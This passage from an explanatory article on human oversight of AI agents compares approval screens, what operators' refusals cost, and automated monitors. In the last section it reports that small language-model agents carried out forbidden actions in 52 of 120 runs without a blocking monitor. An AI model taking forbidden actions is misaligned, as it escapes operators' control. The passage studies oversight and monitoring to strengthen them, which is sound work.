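| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People who saw the consequences were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones than people who saw the short description, and they were also more cautious. If they had been just as cautious but no better at telling the requests apart, they would have approved about 33% of the unsafe requests and 79% of the safe ones. They actually approved fewer unsafe requests and more safe ones than that, so the screen seems to have improved their judgement.

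Most of the improvement came from the added information. Any further gain from organising it by consequence could be due to chance, but people decided faster with the screen organised that way than with the log, taking a median of 33 seconds instead of 39.

The screen did not seem to help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found a similar limit with a diagram of an agent's workflow. In one task, the agent should have copied non-fiction books to a separate sheet, and the diagram plainly lacked that branch. All the participants with the diagram caught the problem, compared with 67% of those with an ordinary chat. But most people with the diagram missed errors when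 the signs were subtle.

The volunteers in Hossain's study were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Operators at work might go weeks without seeing an unsafe request, and could learn to skip over the stated consequences along with everything else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, still lists as an untested hypothesis the idea that previewing an action's effects improves decisions and not only confidence. Added confidence may be a problem, since the display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

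### What it costs to refuse more

Reducing deference takes extra time, even when it works. The consequence screen took people about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description did, which adds nearly five hours over a thousand requests.

Operators who defer less also refuse more requests that they should have approved. In the invented company, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe. After the agent became an employee, operators approved four or five of those 10 and wrongly refused about 20 safe requests. With the old, stricter threshold, they would stop another 1.5 unsafe actions on average but refuse another 30 safe requests. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does more damage than 20 wrongly refused requests. If only one request in 1,000 is unsafe, an unsafe action has to do more damage than 200 wrongly refused requests.

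It makes little sense to ask operators to be equally suspicious of everything, because a wiped drive would easily meet either standard and a badly named file would meet neither. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that people focus on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user.

Asking people less often doesn't always save them time. In Yan's simulated day, people who set rules in advance saw fewer requests, but the total time they spent, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower.

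Software can refuse some requests without an operator. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions automatically, with two small language models as the agents. One of them carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs without blocking and 6 of 120 with it, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 of 120 to 100. That is a much better trade-off than any of the approval screens achieved, but it depends on the monitor having a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of the record and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't verify, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.
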